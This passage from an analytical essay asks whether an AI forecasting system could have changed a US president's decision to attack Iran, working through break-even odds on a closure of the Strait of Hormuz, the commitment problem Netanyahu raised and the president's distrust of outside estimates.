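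The warnings about regime change were clear enough, and Trump evidently understood them, since he set that goal aside and chose to attack for other reasons. The complaint about vagueness is more convincing in the case of the strait. Trump assumed that Iran would surrender before it could close the strait, and there is no report that anyone gave him the odds of that. But several advisers believed he had effectively made up his mind weeks before the final meeting, so a clearer warning would probably have come too late. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* cautions that trying to link a particular piece of intelligence to a particular decision is often futile.

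### What an AI estimate would have needed to change the decision

An AI estimate would have had to reach Trump early, probably before Netanyahu's presentation on 11 February, and address the right questions. A good system would have predicted that the United States could kill Khamenei, and that prediction favored war. More useful questions would have been whether merchant ships would be moving normally through the strait on 1 June and whether the Revolutionary Guards would still control Iran on 31 August, each estimated with and without an attack. AI systems have no proven record on conditional questions like these, and the models that researchers tested on that week's news did better on economics than on politics.

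To change Trump's decision, the estimate would then have had to cross his break-even point. Suppose a president values killing Iran's leaders and breaking its missile force at 40, is sure of achieving both, and counts a long closure of the strait as a loss of 50. He should attack unless the chance of a closure is above 80 percent. An AI system that raised his estimate from 10 to 60 percent would correct a large error without changing his decision. If he counted the closure as a loss of 100, the break-even point would be 40 percent, and the same correction would stop the war.

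Trump seems to have valued the goals highly. Iran had plotted to kill him, he saw it as a uniquely dangerous enemy, and he could become the first president to bring down its clerical government. Netanyahu also argued that waiting was riskier than attacking, because a delay would give Iran time to speed up its missile production and shield its nuclear program from attack. That is a commitment problem, which more accurate estimates of the odds of victory or defeat would not have removed.

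Trump would also have had to trust the system more than his own experience. American commandos had captured Venezuela's president in January without losing anyone, and Iran had responded weakly to the bombing of its nuclear sites the previous June. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew the war would turn out well, Trump answered, "Because it always is." An AI system with hundreds of scored forecasts would have had a much better record, but Trump probably would not have asked to see it.

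Even a figure that both governments accepted might not have helped, because they could have been optimistic about different things. Washington might have seen a 90 percent chance of killing Iran's leaders and wrecking its forces, while the Guards saw an 80 percent chance of staying in power. Both estimates could be right, even though they add up to 170 percent, because both outcomes could happen. The two sides would have needed to agree on how much each would lose and how long the war would last.

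An estimate would have been more likely to change the preparations. According to The Irish Times, the final meeting excluded the treasury and energy secretaries, who would soon have to manage the largest disruption of oil supplies in history. Even a 30 percent chance that Iran would close the strait would have justified inviting them.
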